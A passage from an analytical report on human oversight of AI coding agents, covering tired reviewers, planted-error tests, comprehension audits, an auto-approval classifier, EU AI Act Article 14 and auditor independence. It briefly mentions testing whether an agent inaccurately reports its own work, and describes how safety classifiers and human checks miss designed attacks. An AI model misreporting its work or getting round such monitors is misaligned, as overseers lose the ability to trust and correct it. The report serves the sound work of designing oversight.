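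Their most unusual proposal is to check whether the agent's style changes as the reviewer tires, for example by becoming more confident or easier to skim. Such a change might come from the feedback loop in which training rewards whatever tired people approve. But someone who trusts an agent for good reason may also ask it for short summaries and read them quickly, which would produce the same correlation. A company could test whether the style matters by randomly giving reviewers long or short summaries of comparable changes and counting the faults they catch with each.

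Large datasets don't remove the ambiguity. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects that accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests a quarter. Compared with the rate for all code in early 2024, reviewers by June 2026 were writing 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-written code and 46 percent as many on code with no detected AI use. The researchers think this suggests reduced attention. But the typical regular contributor was also submitting 183 percent more code. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate would fall to 35 percent of its earlier level. Whether that was too few would depend on how much of the extra code needed comments.

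Measuring reviewers also changes how they behave. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the data amount to workplace surveillance and could end up in performance evaluations. Reviewers judged on review time can leave a window open while they do something else.

### Planted errors and their costs

Planted errors are more informative because their number doesn't fall when the agent improves. Suppose a company plants 20 errors in each reviewer's queue. A careful reviewer who catches 80 percent of faults will find 11 or fewer about 1 percent of the time, while a lax reviewer who catches 40 percent will do so about 94 percent of the time. If 90 of the company's 100 reviewers are careful and ten are lax, and it flags everyone who finds 11 or fewer, it would flag about nine lax reviewers and one careful one.

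An unbroken run of approvals is weak evidence of which of the same two reviewers is lax. If 2 percent of changes are faulty and neither reviewer rejects sound work, the careful one has a 20 percent chance of approving 100 changes in a row and the lax one has a 45 percent chance. The lax reviewer is only about twice as likely to produce such a run, but about 94 times as likely to score 11 or less.

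The test is less useful for reviewers in between, because one who catches 60 percent of faults would still fall below the cut-off about 40 percent of the time.

A low score also doesn't prove that the reviewer was wrong to relax. Someone who checks less because the agent has become reliable will miss planted errors too. Only back-checks of approved work would show how many real faults remain. At a catch rate of 40 percent, a reviewer lets through 6 faults per 1,000 changes if 1 percent of them are faulty, but 60 if 10 percent are.

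A company can look for a truce by comparing how many errors reviewers catch in confidential tests and in ordinary reviews, but it should allow the same time for both. Otherwise, a reviewer who catches 16 of 20 errors in a confidential test but only 8 of 20 when a colleague is waiting to release the work may simply have been rushed.

If each planted error takes 15 minutes to review, 20 of them take a reviewer five hours, and someone else has to write them and make sure none reaches customers. Reviewers may also resent being deceived. The practice would be more honest if the company announced in advance that it plants errors, without saying when.

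Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, as airport screeners can learn which projected weapons look artificial. Reusing real faults that the company discovered late would make this harder. Keeping the penalty for a miss mild would also help, because reviewers would have a reason to warn one another about the test if a miss cost someone a bonus. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could instead trigger a break, a change of task or more training.

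Companies can test the agent in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest deliberately deleting a file and then asking the agent to summarise it, to see whether it reports that the file is missing. They also suggest comparing the agent's account of its work with the log of what it did. Both tests could expose omissions that even a careful reader of the agent's reports would miss.

### Rotation, approval runs and fewer prompts

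For code review, Yu and colleagues recommend limiting how much of an agent's work any one person reviews and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. They have not tested either measure.

Re-reading a run of approvals may reveal little when faults are rare. If 2 percent of changes are faulty, 100 approvals from the careful reviewer above would contain about 0.4 faults on average, and 100 from the lax one about 1.2. An inspector could easily find none in either case. Reviewers who knew that 50 approvals in a row led to an inspection could also avoid it by rejecting something trivial at number 49. Inspecting approvals at random would be harder to evade. Reviewers might also take more care if they knew any approval could be re-read, and this might do more good than finding the faults.

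Yu and colleagues also propose showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside the defects that later turned up. This would give reviewers some of the evidence they lose when they stop checking, but only about faults that eventually surface.

Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. This should rest their attention and preserve their skills, but they may still answer to the same manager. To break a truce, a company would do better to borrow a reviewer from a team with no stake in the release. Results from medical-device inspections suggest that the original reviewer could then return without much harm. No one has shown that this approach works for AI review.

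Approval prompts need a different remedy because there are so many of them. In Turan's model of a tiring reviewer, sending fewer actions to a person helps only if the method for selecting them picks out risky actions better than chance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then presenting all its changes at once, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together.

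One way to reduce prompts is to let users write their own rules for what an agent can do. In the small experiment on permission policies, people who did this stopped less overreach than people who approved each action. Letting users choose which prompts to skip may therefore be a mistake, at least without help.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (an automatic check) now makes most of the decisions about which of the agent's actions to allow. Standing permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code don't apply in this mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users have much more reason to read a prompt at that point than to read the hundredth routine one of the day. But Anthropic's study of planted commands tested people under the old arrangement, so it doesn't show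 how well they judge these rarer prompts.

### Comprehension audits

People can approve AI-written research without understanding it, and their approval looks the same whether or not they understood it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, AI writes at least 75 percent of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

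One proposed answer is the comprehension audit, which resembles a doctoral oral exam. Independent auditors who work inside the company select a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They study it before telling the researchers responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice. The researchers must explain the design, how the code behaves and what they concluded, without using AI to produce their answers. Each important part needs at least one researcher who understands it. The researchers don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field knows.

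The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure pauses every release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw what it has already released. The team can appeal, but the pause normally stays in force during the appeal.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. A small audit programme would therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss a single team that had lost track of its work.

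The audits could make it easier to object. At present, a researcher who admits to not following the agent's work holds up colleagues and gains little. If an audit were possible, the same admission might save the team from a pause. Understanding is also hard to fake in front of a well-prepared examiner. But a team can explain its design well and still miss a password that the agent copied into a public file, so the audits would not replace a search for faults.

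The auditors might also enter a truce with the company. After preparing, they can skip the meeting and write a short report explaining why. An auditor who depends on the company's goodwill could do this too often. To limit this, Bodkin and colleagues propose that a review board monitor how often auditors skip the meeting, and that the randomly selected audits be required to go ahead.

No company had tried comprehension audits when Bodkin and colleagues proposed them in 2026. They suggested starting with a pilot that would not restrict development or use. The pilot would show whether auditors can grade understanding consistently, but not how people behave when a failed audit stops a release.

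### Time and credit for objecting

If reviewers keep quiet to avoid trouble, objecting has to cause them less trouble. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight. A company could also give reviewers time that doesn't count against their other work, and postpone the release automatically when they ask for more. These measures address a truce most directly, but none has been properly tested on AI review.

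Paying reviewers for each rejection would encourage them to reject sound work. Paying them for correct verdicts isn't enough, because a reviewer who approves 100 changes unread will be right 80 times if 20 contain faults. The penalty for missing a fault has to be larger than the penalty for rejecting a sound change.

A company could test protected time by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its teams and planting similar errors in the work of both halves. If the teams with protected time caught more of them, the company would know the change had worked. To separate the effects of fear and haste, it could give other teams the extra time without changing the consequences of objecting.

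### Replacing the reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, which moved most routine approvals from people to a classifier. In October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. A classifier isn't under pressure to meet a release deadline or avoid offending colleagues. In the study of planted commands, its catch rate also stayed the same regardless of session length.

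Anthropic supports the change with its analysis of flagged sessions. It found serious harm that the user had not requested in 2.4 percent of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. The sessions came only from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Anthropic also did not assign users to the two modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

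A more basic problem is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 3,000 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because the agent does more in each. Serious harm would then appear in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto-mode sessions. Auto mode's advantage disappears if its sessions are flagged about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often it flags each kind of session.

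The planted commands are better evidence that the classifier outperforms inattentive people, but somebody still has to check the classifier. Anthropic built the classifier and the agent, and ran the comparison. The company has a commercial reason to make the classifier lenient, because each command it wrongly blocks annoys a customer, while a command it should have blocked may never come to light. Customers who no longer read commands are unlikely to notice the leniency.

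An outside firm, Apollo Research, provided a partial check. Over two weeks, it inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work and gave Anthropic some of the ones that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

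Keeping the second set secret made the test much more convincing, because Anthropic could not prepare for it. But the test happened only once, and Anthropic chose to work with the firm. A lasting arrangement would need new secret tests whenever the agent or the classifier changed.

Planted errors are also easier to use when the reviewer is a machine, because a tester can submit thousands of dangerous commands without deceiving anyone or wasting a working day. With 2,000 planted commands and a catch rate near 89 percent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. People could then spend their time checking a random sample of the actions the classifier had allowed, looking for kinds of harm that nobody had thought to plant.

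Even under its scheme, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those reviewers still need the time and standing to refuse a change.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

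The requirement does not apply yet. In 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By the time of the update, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and argues that the amendment mainly gave the EU more time.

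Other critics doubt that the people overseeing these systems can do what the law requires. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) argues that Article 14 assumes overseers have almost superhuman abilities and could become a mere formality. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the law focuses on developers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Context is especially important in a truce, because a reviewer may understand automation bias and have a working stop button, yet leave it alone to avoid angering a manager.

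Detecting a truce will depend largely on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Inspectors could use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, or run an experiment in which they plant faults and count how many people press it.

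For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is useful if they work separately in practice, because a second reviewer who sees that a senior colleague has already agreed may be reluctant to object. But EU or national lawmakers who consider the rule disproportionate can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

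### Who chooses, pays and rotates the auditors

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place for their safety controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there are standards to audit against.

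Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the underlying White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, a strict auditor risks losing the next contract, as strict auditors did in Gujarat before the reforms. The published deadlines don't mention rotating auditors.

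Under the amended EU law, developers of some high-risk systems that need an outside assessment pay the assessor directly but don't choose it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is responsible for assigning the work to an approved testing organisation. Developers therefore can't shop around for a lenient assessor, provided the Commission ignores their preferences. The Commission can also remove an assessor that does the job badly. The law doesn't require assessors to rotate, so the same organisation could keep assessing the same developer for years.

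Outsiders could also work inside AI companies full time. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, and that Anthropic wants governments to make this compulsory. They also point out that such evaluators mostly depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation and have few companies to work with. An evaluator who angers one of six possible clients risks losing a large share of its potential work.

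Government evaluators would not share that worry about income, but they might still hold back criticism to keep getting information, as some of the New York Fed's bank examiners did. They would need a legal right of access to documents and staff, so that a company could not punish a critical report by withholding them. They would also need protection from their own superiors, and perhaps a waiting period before they could work for a company they had examined.

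AI auditors would be harder to rotate than restaurant inspectors. Bodkin and colleagues expect auditors to need training much like a new technical employee's before they can question researchers properly. Frequent moves would waste that training, and auditors would take one company's secrets to a competitor. A government could instead keep most of a team in place and have a visiting auditor repeat some of its work each year. The visitor should choose which work to repeat, because the resident team might steer a newcomer away from whatever it had agreed not to question.
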